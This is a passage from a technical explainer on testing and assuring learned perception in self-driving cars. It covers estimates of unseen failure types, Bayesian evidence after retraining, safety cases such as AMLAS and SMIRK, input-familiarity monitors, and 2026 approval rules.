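Twelve types appeared only once among the 40 logged failures, so the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. This works because if we remove one failure from the log at random, there is a 12 in 40 chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 39. The next failure is in almost the same position, except that it is compared with 40 earlier failures instead of 39.

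The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1 ÷ *n*, and it is noisy when there is little data. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case average squared error between 0.608 ÷ *n* and 0.618 ÷ *n*. With 40 failures, the typical error is up to 12 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 20% or 40%.

If the car drove 2,000 miles to collect these 40 failures, it failed every 50 miles on average and met a new type of failure about every 167 miles. If the engineers fix all 20 known types perfectly and break nothing else, the car will still fail about every 167 miles, always with types of failure not yet seen. A log like this gives a rough limit on how much fixing known problems can improve the car.

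### When the estimate goes wrong

The estimate depends heavily on how failures are sorted into types, which is a matter of judgement. An engineer who files each failure under its exact place and time will have 40 types, each seen once, and an estimate of 100%. Another, who knows no more about the car but groups the 12 unusual failures into 6 pairs, such as "late laser data" and "late pose data" under "timing faults", will have no type seen once and an estimate of zero. A sensible rule is to group two failures if the same fix would have prevented both, but engineers often find out only later whether it would have.

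Repeated failures from one cause also distort the estimate. If the engineers logged 17 laser stalls like Stanley's as separate failures, the estimate would drop from 30% to 21%, because the total would grow while the number of types seen only once stayed the same. The stalls came from a single episode, so they should count as one failure of a new type.

The method also assumes that the next failure will occur on the same roads, and in the same weather and traffic, as the logged ones. In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway rides in California. A year later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, calling the operation an imminent hazard. Sataua (2026), in the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure on 5 November, and that another had tried to get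 round police cars that were slowing traffic. There were no collisions or injuries. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, and a low crash rate there could not rule out this kind of failure on a freeway.

The case also shows that whether a failure counts as new depends on how failures are categorized. Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to pause its freeway rides and make corrections. November's failure was a repeat that the corrections had not prevented if "enters a closed construction zone" is one type, but it may have been new if each arrangement of cones and signs is its own type.

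One way to get more data is to count driving conditions instead of failures, since a car encounters conditions constantly but rarely fails. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing idea to estimate how often a deployed system will be in a state that its data covers fewer than a chosen number of times. For a camera, the states might be combinations of sun angle, road surface and shade. This method can show that a car has hardly ever driven towards a low sun on wet asphalt, but it will miss a stalling hard drive unless somebody thought to list that as a condition.

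Developers also tend to check their results during testing and stop when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a bound that stays valid however often they check. The main test case is software that writes code, but the same reasoning applies to any system that engineers can test on independent samples of its future work.

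The method works like a series of bets against the claim that each test session has at least a 1% chance of producing a new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler betting at full stakes gains 1% after a session without a new failure and loses 99% after a session with one. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum, so reaching it is good evidence that the claim is false. With no new failures, this takes about 300 sessions, almost the same as in a test with a length fixed in advance. The real method is somewhat slower because it divides the money among many stakes and starting times, so that one early failure doesn't ruin the gambler for good.

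Li and colleagues' method can also correct for test sessions that differ from later use, if the developer knows how they differ. Even roughly independent samples are hard to get for a car, because neighbouring miles of one trip share the same road, light and computer. Failures can also cluster closely, as Stanley's stalls did.

### Many rare failures or a few common ones

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of automated vehicles, has argued that the remaining failures may be of very many types, each extremely rare. If so, fixing them one at a time would hardly make the car safer.

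Take two invented cars that both fail once every 1,000 miles. Car A has 10 types of failure, each of which appears every 10,000 miles on average. Car B has 10,000 types, each appearing every 10 million miles. The engineers fix every type perfectly as soon as they see it:

| Test distance | Car A: failures fixed | Car A: miles between failures afterwards | Car B: failures fixed | Car B: miles between failures afterwards |
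|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 10 | About 22 million | About 100 | 1,010 |
| 10 million miles | 10 | Practically none left | About 6,300 | 2,700 |
| 46 million miles | 10 | Practically none left | About 9,900 | 100,000 |

After 100,000 miles, the team working on car B has fixed ten times as many problems as the other team, but its car has improved by only 1%. Judging progress by the number of fixes would rank the two teams in the wrong order.

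If the engineers log failures for the first 100,000 miles without fixing any, the Good–Turing estimate distinguishes the cars. Each car produces about 100 failures, but nearly all of car A's are repeats and nearly all of car B's are new. If the engineers instead fix each problem at once, no type appears twice in either log, and the simple formula gives 100% for both cars. The rate of new failures still distinguishes them, because new failures soon stop on car A.

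A company cannot know in advance, from theory alone, how its car's failures are distributed. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of a new failure must eventually fall towards zero, as long as the possible outputs can be listed one after another. They also note that, however much testing is done, some distribution of rare failures would leave that chance close to 1.

A good reply to Koopman's argument is that a measured crash rate already includes the rare types, in proportion to how often they happen. If car B's engineers observe one crash every 10 million miles, the rare failures together can't be causing crashes more often than that on the same roads. A long tail of rare failures makes a car hard to improve, but doesn't necessarily make it dangerous. However, nobody yet has enough miles to apply this reply to deaths.

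How often a rare failure appears also depends on the size of the fleet. A failure that occurs once every 10 million miles would probably never turn up in a small test programme, but at Waymo's recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would appear roughly five times each quarter. Waymo makes a similar point about pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars. But passengers and other road users are present when these failures are discovered.

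A third reply is that one fix can cover types of failure that nobody has seen. Stanley slowed to 25 mph whenever its camera could not find enough clear road, whatever the reason. The probabilistic height test removed phantom obstacles at thousands of bumps that no engineer had looked at, because the phantoms all had the same cause. This is the best answer to the argument where a common cause exists. But the test did not remove the phantom obstacles that late laser data put on the map, so a resemblance between two failures is weak evidence that one fix will cover both.

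### Adding what engineers already believe

The zero-failure bound uses only the number of miles driven. Engineers usually know other relevant things, such as how carefully they built a backup braking system. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a "prior", a set of probabilities for the failure rate before the test, and updating it with the results. But a complete prior needs a probability for every possible rate, and when failures are rare, a shape chosen for convenience can determine the answer.

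Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need one statement of the form "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*", plus a floor below which no real car could go. From all the priors that fit the statement, they take the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. For a claim that the rate is no higher than *p*, after *n* clean miles, the result is approximately

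confidence = *θe*^(−*εn*) ÷ [*θe*^(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*pn*)]

Here *θ* is the assessor's confidence before the test, 90% in this example. Under the least favourable prior, a good car only just meets the engineers' target *ε*, and a bad one is only just worse than *p*, so it is as hard as possible to expose by testing.

For Stanley, suppose that the engineers had some confidence before the 418 miles that it would average at least 2,000 miles between failures. Their confidence afterwards that it averages at least 500 miles would be:

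| Confidence in 2,000 miles before the test | Confidence in 500 miles after it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 32% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 95% | 97% |

With so few miles, the answer depends mostly on what the engineers believed at the start. Prior belief also matters in Kalra and Paddock's example, where it takes 275 million clean miles to be 95% sure that a car is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million.

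The 90% confidence therefore needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by established methods, or from the record of similar systems after long use. Learned obstacle detectors rarely have either. An assessor who is 90% sure because the test recordings looked good counts that evidence twice if the clean miles include the same recordings.

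The method requires many more miles after a failure. For a target of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, a single death raises the requirement to 3.9 billion miles, even at 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely would require about 1.2 billion miles after the same death.

Conservative assumptions may not help if the data doesn't distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that decides whether to let a car carry on or to intervene. If the log records only that the monitor was wrong, and not whether it intervened needlessly or failed to intervene, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. Stanley's distance between failures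 has this weakness, since it would count a swerve around a phantom obstacle the same as a collision with a missed one.

Sorting the errors takes work, because when a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may still have been necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulator, so the answer depends on how accurate the simulator is.

### What is left of the evidence after retraining

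All of these methods apply to only one version of a system. Retraining a neural network can change its output on any image, including images unrelated to the problem engineers were fixing, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free miles restarts at zero.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases in its crash comparison. It argues that splitting them up would leave too few miles per release for firm conclusions, and that recent miles dominate because the fleet has grown. The April-to-June quarter of 2026 supplied nearly a fifth of the total. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune that constant software changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions from the older miles. The pooled figure is a good measure of the programme's effect on road safety so far, but it is weak evidence that the newest release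 is as safe.

Throwing the old miles away completely also seems wasteful if the new version is probably better. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much they are worth. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The engineers then release version B, and the distance that B has to drive before it earns the same claim depends on how sure they are that it is no worse than A:

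| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 1% doubt that B is at least as safe as A, B needs 19 million miles. With 20% doubt, it needs far more miles than A ever drove, because the assessor began with 90% confidence that A met a very strict target but is confident in B only through its comparison with A. Beyond a certain point, more clean miles for A weaken the case for B, because they are evidence that A is extraordinarily safe, and B could be as safe as an ordinary car and still be less safe than A.

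Being 99% sure that a new version is no worse than the old one is a demanding standard. For example, 100,000 recorded scenes might be replayed through both versions. The old version fails on 10. The new version fixes 8 of those failures but fails on 4 scenes that the old one handled correctly, for a total of 6. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur 19% of the time. The average has improved, but not by enough to be 99% sure that the new version is no worse. The four new failures also show that the old log of failure types no longer describes the car.

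Evidence of safe driving can also lose value when the surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer with the same software. In their example, the share of difficult scenarios drops from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

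That seems reasonable, but the 90% rests on a list of scenarios that engineers already consider difficult. The comparison would miss a summer problem that isn't on the list, such as a heat-related computer fault. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

If engineers can show that a change can increase only one kind of error, earlier evidence about the opposite kind still applies. With the height threshold unchanged, Stanley's probabilistic test always required a larger step than the fixed rule did, so it could mark a pair of readings as an obstacle only if the fixed rule would have marked it too. It therefore could not create a new phantom obstacle on the same data, and earlier evidence about phantoms remained valid as an upper limit. The earlier miles set no such limit on missed obstacles, which the change could make more common. If the algorithm also lowered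 the height threshold, the earlier evidence does not limit phantoms either.

Retraining a neural network almost never shifts its outputs in only one direction. Engineers can replay old recordings through both versions and examine only the scenes where the two disagree. But the recordings contain only what the sensors measured along the path the old version chose. Under the old version, Stanley steered around phantom obstacles, so its logs contain few close measurements of the ground it avoided, where the new version would now drive.

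## Building a safety case for a learned perception module

Engineers who retrain a detector have several kinds of partial evidence: replayed recordings, staged tests, miles without a failure, and knowledge of how the sensors work. A safety case shows how these fit together. It consists of claims that could turn out to be false, evidence such as test reports and logs, and arguments that explain why the evidence is enough to support the claims.

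Engineers can easily leave out the argument that connects the evidence to a claim. For example, Stanley's 0.002% rate of phantom cells supports the claim that the car rarely swerves at nothing only if the test recordings resemble the roads where the car will drive and the laser data arrives on time, which it did not on race day. Writing these conditions down lets other people check them.

Many engineers draw safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, these diagrams show claims and evidence alongside assumptions and context, such as the operational design domain. If the context changes, the main claim may fail even if every test result supporting it is still correct.

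### From a collision to a miss rate

Safety engineers start from a hazard to the whole vehicle, such as hitting a rock, and work back to a numerical requirement for the detector. In an invented example, they accept one collision with a dangerous rock per 10,000 miles, and the car encounters such a rock in its path every 10 miles. The detector can then miss at most 1 such rock in 1,000.

Light complicates this. If a fifth of the rocks lie in shade, the miss rates *m* in sun and shade have to satisfy

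0.8 × *m*(sun) + 0.2 × *m*(shade) ≤ 0.001

A detector that misses 1 in 2,000 sunlit rocks can therefore miss no more than 0.3% of shaded ones. Setting a limit only on the overall rate would be dangerous. Suppose the detector misses 5% of shaded rocks, but only 1% of the rocks in the test recordings are in shade. It would narrowly pass, with an overall miss rate of 0.0995%, but on the road it would miss about 1% of all rocks, ten times the limit.

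The required detection range depends on the car's speed. At 35 mph, braking at half the acceleration of gravity after a 0.2-second delay, Stanley would need about 28 m to stop. The requirement might therefore be that the detector finds rocks at least 25 cm high by the time they are 30 m away, missing no more than 0.05% of them in sun and 0.3% in shade.

Paterson and colleagues work through a similar derivation for a self-driving car that might drive past a stop sign. They start with an acceptable number of missed signs in 1,000 miles, perhaps that of a careful human driver, and consider how many signs the car would meet in that distance. Then they allow for the car's stopping distance and for the many camera frames in which each sign appears. Their detector has to find a stop sign, in the right place, in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 m. Fewer than 1% of frames may contain a false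 detection.

The danger these error rates pose depends on how the errors are spread over time. A detector could meet the 95% requirement by missing every sign in one frame out of 20, which would be harmless, or by missing one sign in 20 completely. At ten frames a second, a false-report rate just under 1% could mean a false stop sign about every ten seconds, unless later software requires several detections in a row. *The missing link* (2021) avoids this ambiguity by pairing each dangerous situation with the sequences of perception errors that would cause harm. For a stop sign, one such sequence might be a miss in every frame from 80 m to 40 m away.

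Paterson and colleagues then convert their requirements into a target for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed, false and badly placed detections, so it could stay the same while misses increase and false reports fall. Developers therefore have to show that a detector with this score also meets the separate requirements. Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics as an open question. The detector also has to reach 0.90 at several glare angles and in normal, bright and dark surroundings, but none of the paper's lighting categories covers a sign half in shadow.

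### What the main methods require

The stop-sign example illustrates AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements apply to the learned component.
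2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can test on a model, covering both its performance and its robustness to varied conditions.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it internally.
5. Test it on separate data that played no part in its development.
6. Install it in the vehicle and test the combination.

Each stage ends with a written argument, and a failed test can send the engineers back to an earlier stage.

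The data has to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Stanley's tuning logs would be relevant, because they came from the same car and sensors on similar roads. But they would be incomplete, because the driver avoided obstacles, and inaccurate, because most of the "obstacle" labels in the side strips were wrong.

AMLAS mainly covers models trained before release, so it would largely not cover Stanley's colour model, which kept relearning the road's colour as the car drove. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends the method to systems that learn by trial and error.

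*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and for requiring manual work that may not scale to vehicles with many learned components. The 2025 version of AMLAS partly addresses the first criticism by adding a log of assumptions about the hardware and the expected inputs, and a claim that somebody will deal with any assumption that fails during use. Paterson and colleagues mention a prostate-cancer tool whose deployment revealed a hazard missing from the original analysis. The tool could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue.

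Car industry standards distinguish between two kinds of problem that affected Stanley. ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions, such as the late arrival of Stanley's laser data. When small tilt errors produced phantom obstacles, every part was working as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards, which arise because a specification or a component's performance isn't good enough.

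*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) summarises the ISO 21448 process. Engineers test the system in the hazardous scenarios they know about and search for others. They then estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario they have not found (missing mass is one possible estimate), and either accept the remaining risk or change the design. The standard also has a chapter on watching for problems after release. ISO had a second edition at the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026.

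ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for production vehicles that use AI, mainly machine learning. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers begin with the safety argument and the AI safety requirements before turning to data and training. They use weaknesses found during operation to update the requirements. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026.

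*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that somebody has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. Working out those rates is much of the difficulty. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for large language models in vehicles, where a slow response could delay steering. ISO/PAS 8800 is easier to apply to simpler systems. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses it for a network that estimates battery charge, and leaves out ISO 21448 because the system has no complex sensors. A perception module does depend on complex sensors, so its developers can't leave out ISO 21448.

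The American standards body UL published *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), or UL 4600, for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, which is the latest, added self-driving trucks. Developers have to write a safety case for the whole product, and the standard includes long lists of prompts for what to consider. Engineers can use these lists to check for hazards that other people have met, but the lists cannot include hazards that nobody has met yet.

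In 2025 ISO also published ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification on designing and testing whole automated driving systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites it alongside the older standards.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues, who work at Swedish research institutes and companies, built it in a two-year project to publish a complete safety case along with the code and data. They followed the AMLAS method and believe that nobody outside the group that invented it had applied all of it before. They warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

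When the radar detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

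The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road on a clear day, with no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and a top speed of 70 km/h. The sun is overhead, so shadows are short and the case avoids most of the trouble Stanley's camera had.

The team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing, which they call ghost braking. They judged that a driver could make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but could do nothing about ghost braking. This may explain why the requirements let the detector miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 m but allow false detections in only 0.1% of images. This judgment also makes the safety case depend on an attentive driver, and the operator in the Tempe crash was looking down.

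The detector must also identify pedestrians with at least 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took this figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked that it worked in their simulations. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions.

The simulator offered eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The team trained the network on a casually dressed man, a businessman, a woman in business-casual clothes and a cylinder. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification, which engineers who had not developed the network carried out. This was a good precaution, because a network that had merely memorised the training figures would probably have failed on the new ones. The verification data contained 208,884 images:

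| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the monitor meets every requirement, but it meets the one in the bottom row only under a looser limit than the written one. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, while the results section allows 3%. One of the two figures may be a mistake. As the requirements are written, neither version of the system meets all four, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the monitor causes too many misses.

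The team also ran the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 m from the car. SMIRK also ignored the geometric shapes in all 13 encounters, and did so again when the team repeated them with slight random changes to the numerical settings. Even if those 26 runs were independent, they would be compatible with ghost braking in about one in nine such encounters.

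The most serious limitation that Borg and colleagues admit is that the simulator contains only what somebody puts in it. The simulated data therefore included very few objects other than pedestrians, whereas a real roadside is full of signs, bins and bushes. All the simulated pedestrians also had the same radar signature. The team designed SMIRK only for upright people, so the safety case does not cover someone who has fallen in the road.

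Other researchers have since applied safety cases to more complex systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable arguments for SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision, language and action. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) calculates confidence values across a safety case for an object detector and links them to evidence from its operation. Engineers could use these values to notice when a claim is getting weaker, but not to find hazards that no claim covers.

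### Monitors for unfamiliar input

A monitor for unfamiliar input measures how far new data lies from the training data and raises an alarm beyond some threshold. SMIRK's monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers (here 1,024) and then tries to rebuild it. Because it has practised only on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and strange ones badly. If the original has pixel values *x*ᵢ and the rebuilt image has values *y*ᵢ, the error is the average of

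(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

over all *n* values. SMIRK treats an image as unfamiliar if this average exceeds 0.004.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but a strange object made too little difference to the total error. They got better results by using only the area around the detected object. The monitor was still unreliable for objects closer than 10 m, so they switched it off at that range.

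Other monitors record the activity of the detector's artificial neurons on the training data, fit a Gaussian to it, and measure how far the activity for each new input falls from the centre. Stanley's software compared a pixel with the road colour in much the same way. *TRIM* (2026) describes a monitor of this general type for lidar detectors and notes that a network's early layers have proved more informative than its final ones, because they keep more spatial detail.

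The SMIRK results show how much a monitor's error rates can depend on the test data. Borg and colleagues ran the same monitor, with the same threshold, on two sets of simulated images:

| Figures in the test images | False detections within 80 m, before and after | Correct detections that the monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | 444, then 13 | 20 of 101,320 (0.02%) |
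| Businesswoman, child, construction worker | 330, then 23 | 2,762 of 151,976 (1.8%) |

The monitor rejected every geometric shape in both sets, but its rate of false alarms about real pedestrians was about 90 times higher in the verification data. There it added nine misses for each false detection it removed, all of them within 50 m of the car. The construction worker accounted for 92% of the added misses. The training data contained nobody in work clothes, so in a sense the monitor was right that he looked unfamiliar. But the detector had recognised him anyway, and the monitor overruled it. (The remaining false detections were mostly distant children whose outlines the network had drawn badly. Braking for them would have been correct.)

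SMIRK also never reconsiders an object that its monitor has rejected. If the monitor wrongly rejects a pedestrian in one frame, this rule can cancel the emergency brake for the rest of the encounter, whereas without it the pedestrian could still trigger braking a tenth of a second later. A driverless car would need a different response to unfamiliar input, such as slowing down.

The opposite problem is an error that looks familiar. Here is how a monitor might respond to four things that Stanley's camera could have met:

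| Input | Familiar? | Is the detector right? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit dirt road | Yes | Yes | No alarm |
| Drivable grass after miles of dirt | No | Yes | False alarm |
| Thick dust | No | No | Useful alarm |
| Brown rock on a brown road | Yes | No | No alarm |

Lowering the threshold would not help much with the rock, because the rock looks almost exactly like the road on which the detector usually succeeds. Stanley's laser data had the same weakness, since a height that was wrong by 20 cm because of a tilt error still looked like an ordinary measurement.

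Some monitors also have nothing to examine when a detector misses an object. SMIRK's monitor runs only after the network has reported a pedestrian, so it can cancel detections but not add them. *TRIM* points out that monitors relying on a detector's confidence have the same problem, because a missed object may leave no detection to check. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) is part of newer work that tries to predict the misses themselves. Such a predictor has to learn from examples, so it too may do badly on types of miss that nobody has recorded.

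### A fragment for a shadow fix

Imagine a successor to Stanley with a neural network that finds obstacles in the camera image and can steer the car. It keeps swerving at shadows, so the engineers retrain it until the swerves stop. Their safety case might claim that on dry desert roads in daylight, at up to 35 mph, cast shadows neither cause unsafe swerves nor hide obstacles. That claim would rest on four smaller ones:

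1. On clear ground, shadows cause no more than one swerve in 1,000 miles.
2. The camera detector misses no more than 0.3% of obstacles in shade, counting any that it first reports less than 30 m away as missed.
3. When the detector's confidence is low, the car slows to a speed at which it can stop for anything the lasers detect.
4. The remaining risk from untested conditions is acceptably small.

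The team could test the claim about swerves by driving about 3,000 miles on shadowed roads without one. The claim about missed obstacles needs staged tests, with data that covers at least these factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Height of the sun | Below 10°, 10–30°, above 30° |
| Direction of the sun | Ahead, behind, to the side |
| Surface | Pale gravel, brown dirt, dry lake bed |
| Light on the object's position | Full sun, full shade, edge of a shadow |
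| Object | None, 25 cm brown rock, 25 cm dark rock, bush, fence post |

That makes 405 combinations, of which 216 have an object in full or partial shade. If the car approached each of those 216 five times at 35 mph and missed nothing in the 1,080 runs, the result would support the 0.3% limit for shade as a whole, provided the combinations occur about equally often on real roads. It would show much less about any single combination, because five approaches without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of 45%. The engineers should also keep some rocks out of the training data, as the SMIRK team did with its human figures.

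With the sun 10° above the horizon, a 25 cm rock casts a 1.4 m shadow, which may be easier to see than the rock itself. If a network has learned to detect rocks mainly by their shadows, training it to ignore shadows could make it miss rocks in bright light. The team should therefore also run the old and new versions on the same full-sun recordings and look for rocks that only the old version found.

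The low-confidence speed would have to be no more than 20 mph for the car to stop before hitting the rock in the earlier laser example. The probabilistic test missed that 25 cm rock at 25 m and detected it only at 10 m. At Stanley's 25 mph, the car needs about 15 m to stop, including a 0.2-second delay. That distance is within the lasers' 22 m range, but the car would still hit the rock at about 16 mph.

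The lower the speed limit, the more time each false alarm from the monitor wastes. If the monitor reported low confidence for a tenth of a 132-mile course that the car would otherwise drive at 35 mph, slowing to 20 mph there would add about 17 minutes, more than Stanley's winning margin of about 11 minutes. The speed limit also doesn't help when the network confidently mistakes an obstacle for road, so the engineers can't use it to excuse a poor result in the missed-obstacle test.

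The claim about untested conditions is the hardest to support. The safety case should at least list the gaps that the team knows about, perhaps like this:

> We have not tested wet ground, moving shadows, objects lower than 25 cm, a dirty lens in low sun, or shadows combined with late laser data. Our estimate of failures of unknown types assumes that the car will drive on roads like those in our tests.

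Stanley's team never had to write such a case, but its published results can be compared with the claims that one would contain:

| Claim | Published evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows do not create phantom obstacles in the laser map | A lidar times its own light, and only 0.002% of driven cells were phantoms | Strong, mainly because of how a lidar works |
| Tilt errors rarely create phantom obstacles | The fall from 12.6% to 0.002% on separate recordings | Good for similar roads, if the laser data arrives on time |
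| The lasers detect dangerous obstacles in time | 22.0% of unlabelled roadside cells marked as obstacles, and 180 of 181 test obstacles avoided | Weak |
| The camera detects obstacles in shade | Detection rates that combine sun and shade | None |
| The car slows down when the camera is unreliable | A rule that limits speed to 25 mph without 40 m of clear road | Partial, since a poor colour model could report clear road wrongly |

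The 180 avoided obstacles are weaker evidence that the lasers worked than they seem. One failure in 181 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.6%, nearly nine times the limit for shaded rocks in this example. The published account also does not give the obstacles' heights or the lighting conditions.

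## Who approves a learned fix, and what happens after release

Countries differ over who decides whether a safety case is good enough. Under type approval, a government authority examines a type of vehicle and certifies it before anyone may sell it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the legal standards, and the government can investigate later. In an independent assessment, an outside organisation examines the evidence and gives an opinion, which need not be legally binding. These arrangements can overlap. For example, European authorities leave much of the examination to technical services, testing organisations that the authorities appoint and manufacturers pay.

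A learned fix is difficult for any of them to approve because it arrives as a software update, often within weeks of the failure. Re-examining the whole car for every update would delay urgent repairs, but if an authority examined the car only once, its certificate would soon apply to software that no car was running.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rules | Does the maker need a safety case? | Who examines it before release? | What happens when the software changes? |
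|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No | Nobody | The maker releases the update, and files a recall report if it fixes a safety defect |
| UN Regulation 185 | Yes | A national approval authority or its technical service | The maker reports the change, and the authority decides whether the approval still holds |
| European Union | Yes, in substance | Same | Same |
| United Kingdom | The 2024 Act leaves the details to regulations | The government | Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

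American federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well a computer drives. A company can therefore put a driverless car with ordinary controls on the road without showing NHTSA any argument that it is safe. Some states also require a permit. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used its permit to bar Waymo from freeways.

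Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations adopted two regulations for these vehicles on 24 June 2026. Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's certificates. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States and Canada, which would have to write it into their own law before it applied there. A new UN regulation takes effect at least six months after the UN notifies the member countries, so Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026.

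According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, both texts require a safety case and an audited safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and handling hazards. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and it may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. The last rule would exclude Stanley's colour model, but not the learned settings of its laser detector, which the team set before the race.

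According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects UN vehicle documents, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service. Under this approach, an audit examines how a company makes and checks its fixes, rather than each fix. This may be the only workable method for software that changes every few weeks, but a company can follow a good procedure and still release a bad fix.

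The EU already had its own rules in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document their hazards and safety concept, and authorities to audit the management system and test the car. It originally limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to track which updates affect features that an authority has approved.

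Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is almost the same as the UN's. It makes a named company responsible for how each authorised car drives, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services before that.

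### What happened to Waymo's fixes

Waymo has to describe each safety defect and its remedy in a recall report, which NHTSA publishes. These reports are an unusual source of information on how fixes turn out, although Waymo wrote them.

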